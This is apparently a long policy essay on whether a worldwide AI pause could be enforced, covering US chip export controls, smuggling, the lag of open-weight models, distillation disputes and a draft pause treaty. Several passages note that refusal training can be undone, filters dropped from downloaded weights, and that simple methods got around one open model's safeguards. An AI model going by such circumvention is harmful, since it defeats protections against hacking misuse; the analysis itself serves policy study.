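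The word "lawful" offered less protection than it suggests, because American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant. The law used to leave people some privacy because agencies lacked the staff to read all these records. Anthropic argued that AI can automatically combine the scattered records into a picture of any person's life, across the whole population, so a shortage of staff would no longer limit surveillance.

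Anthropic could refuse because it controlled access to its models, but a company's refusal is a weak safeguard for civil liberties. The department can turn to a competitor with fewer objections, or it could run a model with downloadable weights, which no supplier can withdraw.

### Who gains when a technology spreads

Citizens gain most from a technology that, like the encryption program PGP, is useful to one person acting alone and needs nobody's permission. Luther's printers benefited instead from working under dozens of rulers, some of whom welcomed them, so a printer in trouble could move to the next city.

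Rulers gain most when a technology becomes more powerful with scale. Police with a hundred thousand cameras linked to a register of faces get far more use from facial recognition than a private citizen with one camera. Rulers also gain when everyone depends on a few companies, because a government can give orders to those companies instead of pursuing their users.

China's internet grew in this way. By 2016 it had about 721 million users, and in 2017 all ten of its most visited websites were domestic, compared with only three to five of the top ten in Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. Each new user made the Chinese platforms more attractive and reduced demand for foreign ones. The Chinese platforms had to employ censors and remove posts when the government told them to. The cell phones and cable modems that Clinton had counted on did spread, but they moved conversations from kitchens to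 servers that the state could search.

AI has some features of both kinds. A small model on a laptop can translate a banned article or explain how to install a VPN without officials knowing. But reading a whole country's messages takes data and computing power that governments have and citizens lack. As models become cheaper to run, both benefit, but a state searching millions of records may save far more than a citizen asking one question.

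Unrestricted AI development makes surveillance cheaper, including for governments that would never have agreed to a pause. A fair comparison weighs this against the fear that enforcing a pause would require a surveillance state.

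## American export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mostly by requiring a small number of large companies to obtain licenses. The controls are therefore the best test so far of whether a government can restrain AI through hardware without the mass surveillance that supports China's internet controls. However, they are not a pause, because they are meant to keep China behind and do not limit what American companies may build at home.

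### Why chips are a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a scarce input through which a government can control a technology. The leading AI chips depend on Nvidia, which designs them in the United States, as well as on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and its Dutch supplier ASML. They also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the processor quickly. Three companies make nearly all HBM. A country that loses access to any of these suppliers must reproduce decades of engineering before it can compete.

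The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Chip factories everywhere use some American tools or software, so a Taiwanese factory may need an American license to ship to a Chinese customer.

A single chip is easy to hide, but a data center large enough to train a frontier model is harder to hide because it needs a lot of cooling equipment, some of it on the roof.

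### From the first controls to the diffusion rule

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules, which covered powerful AI chips, the equipment for making them and some kinds of help from Americans to Chinese chip plants. The rules restricted a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023, BIS (2023) tightened the rules, saying it wanted to keep China from using critical technologies to modernize its military. The new rules also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

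In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its efforts to build its own chip industry. The next month BIS (2025) required foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, to do more checks on their customers. The checks are meant to keep Chinese designers from using shell companies to have restricted chips made.

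These rules targeted China and a few other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have covered the whole world. It sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none, and most of the world faced limits in between. The rule also restricted exports of some advanced models' weights. Most of its requirements were due to take effect on May 15, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm.

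That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that chip companies and friendly governments had protested. The rule needed countries that were not rivals to accept limits for the sake of an American lead, and gave them little in return. A worldwide pause would also need their cooperation, but it could at least offer them the same protection from dangerous AI as everyone else.

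The withdrawal left companies unsure which of the older rules still applied. BIS took until May 31, 2026, to confirm that companies headquartered in China needed licenses wherever they operated, according to Wise, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring.

### Selling to China again

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for this for months. Under a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny such sales and began to judge each application separately. The exporter had to certify that American buyers had enough chips and that the recipient had adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The chips therefore passed through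 the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff on them.

Washington approved sales of Nvidia AI chips to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China.

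On November 19, a new rule closed two of the largest remaining gaps. One was that Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centers, which the controls on physical shipments did not prevent. Suppliers now need a license to send chips to any data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China. A chip's total is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

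The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw an unusually high risk that buyers would pass chips on to China. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. BIS (2026) announced the rule as one on "super intelligence" technology, by which it meant ordinary AI chips and servers rather than AI that surpasses humans.

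Congress was preparing to tighten the controls. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would stop ASML from selling China the best chipmaking machines it can still buy. The Chip Security Act, in its original form, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location.

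### How large the gap in computing power is

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers without going inside. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe the method:

1. They bought satellite images of the site, in Inner Mongolia, and counted and measured the cooling units. These show how much heat a building can get rid of, and so how much power its computers can use.
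2. They left out a group of nearly identical buildings that had too little cooling for AI chips.
3. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapor above a cooling tower or the colored ghosts that moving fan blades leave in an image.
4. They used the date when each building opened and estimates of Huawei's sales four months earlier to work out which chips were inside. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type.
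5. They converted the total into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. One 910C counts as 0.76.

The result was 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of it is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028.

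China has more computing power than its own data centers provide, because its companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented computing power at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast predates the November rule. The table compares these amounts, treating an H200 as equal to an H100 because they compute at about the same speed.

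| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| November 2026 license threshold for one data center | 760 |
| Huawei's site at Horinger | 81,000 |
| H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 |
| All Ascend 910C chips sold by March 2026 | 690,000 |
| Foreign computing power rented by Chinese companies, 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 |

If these estimates are right, Chinese companies were renting more computing power abroad than Huawei had supplied through all its 910C sales. For years, therefore, the controls had done more to restrict where the chips were located than who used them. The chips in Hong Kong would fill more than seven sites like Horinger, and it was Beijing that kept them out.

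A fourteenfold gap in hardware does not keep a rival from a given ability for very long. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Peter Barnett reports, a developer with the leader's algorithms but one fourteenth of its computing power could match the leader's present model after about two years and five months at the low rate, or eight months at the high rate. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests a lag of up to nine months, close to the faster estimate, though Chinese developers also shorten the delay through distillation, which means training on the outputs of stronger American models.

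### Smuggling

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first acknowledgment that advanced Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

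Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing chips to China, but the hearing did not establish the number. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, called the answers evasive. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, but after the Chinese company Alibaba agreed to become its main customer, it raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, not far short of Horinger's capacity. A single intermediary could therefore matter a great deal, although this is not an estimate of smuggling, since Megaspeed could have kept many of the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them out.

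The case also shows how companies can follow the wording of the rules and still defeat their purpose. Suppliers could sell to Megaspeed without a license because it was a Singapore company on paper. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, yet Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible supplier was the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. The affiliate could buy chips freely because the controls did not cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

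McGuire, who wants stricter controls, blames the government for leaving so much enforcement to private companies. Huang partly agrees. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling but that no company could stop it alone. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on December 17.

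### Whether the controls help Huawei

Huang has argued for years that the controls are self-defeating because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia would earn a lot of money if Washington accepted this argument, but a precedent supports it. American limits on encryption exports helped the German software firm Brokat in the same way.

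In December 2026, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Handling traffic means running a finished model, which is much easier than training one. But Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

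Brokat, however, needed only programmers, while Huawei needs machines and memory that the controls also restrict. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated a larger gap, arguing that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. The estimates differ by a factor of at least eight, but both put Huawei far behind Nvidia.

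High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest constraint on Huawei's production of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But by then Nvidia will also get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply that year, its chips would provide only about 11% as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

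The software for Chinese chips is also buggy and poorly documented, so developers who can get Western chips have good reason to prefer them. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe China's plentiful electricity as a possible way to narrow the gap. That electricity makes up for inefficient chips but not for a shortage of them.

Both sides of the argument are partly right. Banning sales of Nvidia's chips to China gives Huawei more customers, but banning sales of chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. Restricting only finished chips would probably help a rival's chip industry considerably. The United States restricts both, and so far the limits on machines seem to matter more.

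Relaxing the controls might not slow Huawei much either. China was developing its own chips well before the AI boom, and when Washington offered the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect that effort. Four years of American restrictions may have convinced Chinese officials that they could not rely on Nvidia. If so, the controls did speed up China's drive for independence, and selling chips again has not reversed that effect.

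### What a pause could borrow

The controls partly answer the objection that nobody can enforce a pause. Despite smuggling and loopholes, they have kept China, a large and determined country, well behind in computing power for years. Some chip smuggling also matters less than the copying of a model's weights would, because each chip is only a small part of a data center.

Epoch AI's work on Horinger is also encouraging, because a few researchers with commercial images could tell which buildings probably held AI chips and roughly when each opened. Inspectors with access to the site could do much better. But cooling towers show only how much a data center can compute, so inspectors would need another way to learn whether it was being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. A determined government might also conceal its cooling equipment, which Huawei had no obvious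 reason to do.

Turning the controls into a pause would be difficult because a pause would burden the United States much more. The controls cut American companies off from only one market, while a pause would restrict Nvidia's largest customers at home.

Bostrom suggested that a leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, and the controls could still help it do so by slowing its rivals. So far, though, American officials have aimed to stay ahead, and the export rules don't require anyone to use the extra time for safety.

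A pause that included China would need Chinese consent, which the controls probably make harder to get. The controls also give China a reason to replace every foreign supplier, which may shorten the time they remain effective. If China succeeds, Washington will no longer be able to restrain Chinese AI by refusing export licenses, and a joint pause will depend on Beijing supervising its own chip factories.

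### Who bears the controls

The new powers apply mostly to companies. Chip exporters must get licenses, foundries must investigate who designed a chip, and data centers must know who ultimately owns their large customers. The November rule's threshold is 760 H100s, which would cost about $23 million at $30,000 a chip and is far more than a private person would rent. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Officials can enforce these rules without reading anyone's messages or searching home computers.

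The 2022 controls do restrict some individuals by limiting the work that American engineers may do for advanced Chinese chip plants, even outside the United States. Other countries have little say over rules that affect them. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the November rule provides for import restrictions and blacklisting against countries that tolerate evasion. The United States therefore decides which customers a data center operator in Malaysia may serve.

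The greater danger to liberty is arbitrary power over business. The government treated the H200 as too dangerous for China, then allowed its sale in exchange for a tariff after the seller's chief executive had lobbied the president. It put the November rule into force on publication and invited comments afterward. In the rule, it also asserts that some data centers had already broken the law by serving Chinese companies remotely, a claim Morrison Foerster considers contestable. A company that depends on licenses has good reason not to criticize the officials who grant them, as software vendors had during the dispute over encryption.

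These burdens would spread if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed for dangerous training to a few hundred. A license threshold of 760 chips would then miss some dangerous projects, and a government that lowered it would have to check many more customers, beginning with universities and small companies.

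## AI models that anyone can download

Controls on chips can slow the training of new AI models, but they do little about models whose weights are already public. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed models by only a few months, which is the clearest evidence from AI itself that the technology spreads whatever governments do. How much a pause would slow this spread depends partly on how much the developers who trail rely on the work of the leading companies.

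### Why nobody can take a model back

People use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these options, as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. The paper is by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities.

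Some safeguards are filters that run alongside a model, and whoever downloads the model can leave them out. Others are trained into the weights so that the model refuses certain requests, but more training can often undo that. Users also keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so its developer can't foresee everything people will do with it.

Downloading a large model is easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even stored at half a byte each, they would fill the memory of about 19 Nvidia H100 chips. At $30,000 a chip, that is more than half a million dollars. Few people own such hardware, but many can afford to rent it for a few hours. Much smaller models run on a laptop.

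### From a leak to a business strategy

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download, and Meta could not get them back. That July Meta itself published the next version, Llama 2. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calls it the first open model to come close to the most capable models.

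Chinese companies then took the lead. *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), lists the most important open-weight releases of each year. None of the four from 2023 was Chinese, but two of the four from 2024 were, and so were nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026. The first of those nine was DeepSeek's R1, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026 and published its weights on November 4.

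A company that gives its model away can still earn money by running it for customers. Open models are also cheap, which attracts users. According to Mozilla's chief technology officer, quoted in Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as one fiftieth of the cost. Chinese developers probably have another reason to release their models, since they are short of chips and foreign customers who download a model don't run it on the developer's chips.

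### How many months behind?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days major open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index combining many tests, then counted the days between the two releases. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1, 2026, and was 175 days behind.

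Others have used different tests. Epoch AI keeps its own general index and a cybersecurity index, whose results Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. AISI tests models on hacking tasks. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open technology, compared the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, combined results from 17 benchmarks.

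| Source | What it compared | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
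| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the lag on different dates. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's had grown from 64 days to 93 by December 3. This also explains much of the cybersecurity figure. The best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored between two OpenAI models from March and April. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so it was only four or five months behind at its release, within AISI's range.

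The gap between open and closed models also depends on the type of test. Open models do worse on private questions, perhaps because developers can train on public ones, deliberately or by accident. They also seem weaker at long tasks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, matched closed models four months older on short exercises. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it matched only a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the attack result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

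All these figures measure the lag from a closed model's release. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good models in private earlier, so the lag behind the leading companies' internal models is longer, by an unknown amount.

It is also not clear that the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so its July figure was an improvement for open models. Its later report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on new hacking tests as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and concluded that the gap had "broadly held". The LessWrong post found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek R1, but by Raschka's measure R1 was further behind than either Llama 3.1 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models seem to have stayed within a year of the best closed ones since 2024, and usually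 well within it.

### How falling costs spread an ability

Even if nobody published model weights, better training methods would make AI capabilities more widely available. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that as a given level of ability requires less compute, more developers can afford to reach it. The performance effect is that every developer gets more ability from the same compute, so those with the most compute reach new levels first.

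Suppose that an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and that better methods cut the requirement threefold each year. After *n* years it takes

10^26 / 3^*n* FLOP

The table adds the rental cost, starting from the $100 million that Sastry and colleagues gave as a minimum for a run of this size. It also shows how long the run would take on 760 H100s if each chip does about 400 trillion useful operations a second. The November 2026 export rule requires a license for more than 760 H100s.

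| Years from now | FLOP needed | Rental cost | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | $100 million | 10.5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33 million | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $11 million | 14 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $3.7 million | 5 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | $410,000 | 16 days |

In five years, a university department could therefore afford to create an ability that only the richest companies can create today, even if chips got no better. Threefold a year is the lowest rate that Peter Barnett reports. At tenfold a year, the cost after five years would be $1,000. These are extrapolations, and nobody knows whether either rate would last five years, especially during a pause.

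The leading developers benefit from the same methods. A company that still used 10^26 FLOP five years from now could train a model that would take 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. It would also be the first to discover any new dangers, and Pilz and colleagues think this gives the largest developers a special responsibility to prepare others for them.

The cost of running models has also fallen. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model about five months older, on hacking exercises that both always solved. Opus cost $12.50 per exercise and V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

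At the rates Barnett reports, a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's compute would be about eight months behind at best. The best open models trail by only three to seven months, so their developers probably have more than a fourteenth of the leader's compute or some other help. They may also put a larger share of their compute into a single model, since they have fewer customers to serve.

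### The quarrel over distillation

Developers may get help from distillation, in which they send many questions to a stronger model and train their own model to imitate its answers. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so they can copy some abilities even from a closed model. Distillation is normal practice. For example, DeepSeek trained six smaller models on R1's answers and released them alongside R1.

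In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies conceded that distillation is a legitimate technique, but said that it formed "the core" of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

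The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless, according to the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use. The spokesperson accused Washington of applying a double standard and seeking a monopoly over computing power, and threatened retaliation if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The two governments were preparing for talks at the time.

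Neither government disputes that distillation is widespread, and a breach of a company's terms of use mainly concerns that company. The more important question for a pause is whether the Chinese companies could have made the same progress without distillation. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. That would be a small share of the text used to train a large model, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. But a small amount of good material can help a lot in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and to carry out tasks.

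British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro, was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws but close to them in other areas. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. This is plausible because American companies train their models to refuse many hacking requests, and a model trained on their outputs would learn little from the refusals.

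There is also evidence that Z.ai and Moonshot AI are skilled in their own right. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success is that the company is very good at its work. Z.ai dates from 2019, and the first GLM model appeared in March 2021, well before ChatGPT. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* credits the model's progress to a much larger amount of additional training, including trial and error across hundreds of subject areas. On a difficult coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7% to 58.2% and came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. A model that had only imitated others would be unlikely to do so well. Distillation has probably saved these companies months of work, but the public evidence does not show that they would be helpless without it.

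### Who would hold the power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argues in his influential essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power "in unsustainable ways". He reasons that if AI is as powerful as its critics fear, whoever is allowed to have it will have power over everyone else. Companies and officials with that much power may abuse it, and people barred from studying or using the technology will be less able to defend themselves.

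The argument gets stronger as AI becomes more capable, which is awkward for people who support restrictions because they expect extremely capable AI. Open models also serve people whom large companies ignore. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

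But publishing a model's weights does more to help people use the model than to help them build one. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data, so users can alter these models but could not rebuild them. The best open models also come from a handful of companies, which could stop publishing them at any time.

Howard's objection applies more to licensing than to a pause. Requiring a license to possess advanced models would protect the few companies that obtained one. A pause on training larger models would hold those companies back while smaller ones caught up, and might leave the industry less concentrated. But the people enforcing the pause would gain power and could favor some companies over others.

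### Resilience or denial

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that trying to keep AI from dangerous people is a brittle policy, because it fails as soon as one capable model is released or leaked. They prefer resilience, making society better able to withstand misuse. A salesman and a swindler can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defenses such as email filters, which work whatever software the swindler uses.

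In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict AI's most powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

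Yet the example Uren had in mind also shows what a delay can achieve. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that this head start lasted about five months, until Z.ai's Chinese model GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone. In their tests, simple methods usually got around GLM-5.3's safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI's results for other open models are broadly similar.

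Defenders therefore needed both policies, because the time gained by restricting the model helped only if they used it to make repairs. Five months is enough to fix many flaws in well-maintained software, but probably not to replace the old equipment in hospitals and power stations.

The case for resilience is strongest when attacks are frequent and limited, so that people can learn from each one. Resilience offers less protection against an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions before anyone had time to adapt, or against an AI system that nobody could control. Narayanan and Kapoor think the second danger is remote because they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Much of the disagreement about open models stems from disagreement about this forecast.

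### What Moonshot left out

A developer can also remove a dangerous ability before publishing a model. Moonshot took material about cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, saying that it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

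| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Some hacking skill presumably comes with general programming skill, which Moonshot had every reason to keep. The effect of leaving out material should last longer than that of training a model to refuse, because someone who downloads the model would have to teach it what is missing. But DeepSeek's model was already available and scored higher, so an attacker lost little. Even so, Moonshot made the cuts without any law requiring them, and accepted a lower score in a competitive market.

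### Washington and Beijing

The US government has both encouraged open models and worried about them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported American open-weight models, partly so that other countries would build on American technology. Mozilla wrote that by September 2026 Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

If the United States forbade its own companies to publish model weights, people would use Chinese open-weight models instead, which are already ahead of the American ones. If it forbade Americans to download Chinese models, it would have to block websites or punish users, much as China does with foreign news.

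China's government has promoted open models as a contribution to the world, and it gains influence when foreign companies depend on Chinese models. But its incentives could change. Criminals can use Kimi or GLM against a Chinese bank as easily as against an American one, and Beijing may not want to publish a model that gives its army an advantage. If China stopped publishing its models, that would slow the spread of the best models more than any American law would.

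### Would a pause at the frontier stop the spread?

If only the American leaders paused, the followers would catch up with them. How quickly depends on how much of the followers' progress is their own. Suppose they are four months behind, measured at the speed at which the leaders had been advancing, and get no further help once the pause begins:

| Followers' own speed, compared with the leaders' before the pause | After six months | After a year |
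|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 months ahead | 8 months ahead |
| Half | 1 month behind | 2 months ahead |
| A quarter | 2.5 months behind | 1 month behind |

The followers would probably do somewhat better than this at first, because they could still distill the leaders' existing models. Once they caught up, they would have no better models to learn from. A short pause by the leaders alone is therefore less risky than it looks if the American agencies are right about distillation, and more risky if the Chinese companies' own research accounts for most of their progress. American officials who call distillation the core of China's strategy have strengthened, perhaps unintentionally, the case that the United States could risk slowing down.

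A pause that also bound the Chinese companies would prevent new abilities from being created and spreading, but existing ones would still spread. Open models could still reach the level at which development had stopped, probably within a year, and better methods would keep making that level cheaper to reach. Governments would have to accept that everyone would have models as capable as the best ones at the start of the pause. This is a reason to set the limit below the point of serious danger, and an argument against the proposal to wait until AI is close to dangerous.

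Governments could also forbid developers to publish the weights of models above a certain level. Such a rule would face the free-speech objections that American courts raised over encryption. But it would apply only to the few organizations that can train such models, and they could hardly publish weights in secret. Someone might still steal the weights or leak them, as someone did with LLaMA's, so developers would also need much better security. Enforcing a rule against models that people have already downloaded would mean searching private computers.

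## A draft treaty for a worldwide halt, and the fear of a surveillance state

The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt mostly leaves alone the models people have already downloaded and tries to stop anyone from building better ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, Peter Barnett and three colleagues at MIRI propose fifteen articles on chips, training, research, inspection and the use of force. They call their numbers guesses and concede that governments do not yet want such a treaty. A version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and carries a warning that the writers are not well versed in international law.

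### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would join the treaty first, then press other countries to follow. Barnett and his colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

An Executive Council, which at first has only these two members, makes every major decision by consensus. It appoints a Director-General to head a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff keep a register of chips, coordinate inspections and decide which research is too dangerous. In an emergency the Director-General can change the limits on training, chips and research immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

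Other members have no vote. They may suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the United States and China agree on it. The draft allows more seats to be added to the council, and countries such as France and India would probably insist on them. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

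### The limits on training

The draft sets four thresholds.

| Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | The developer must report the training run, open its code and data to review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may give an existing model this much further training |
| 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may carry out the training run at all |
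| 16 H100-equivalents, in speed or memory | The owner must keep the chips in a registered, monitored facility |

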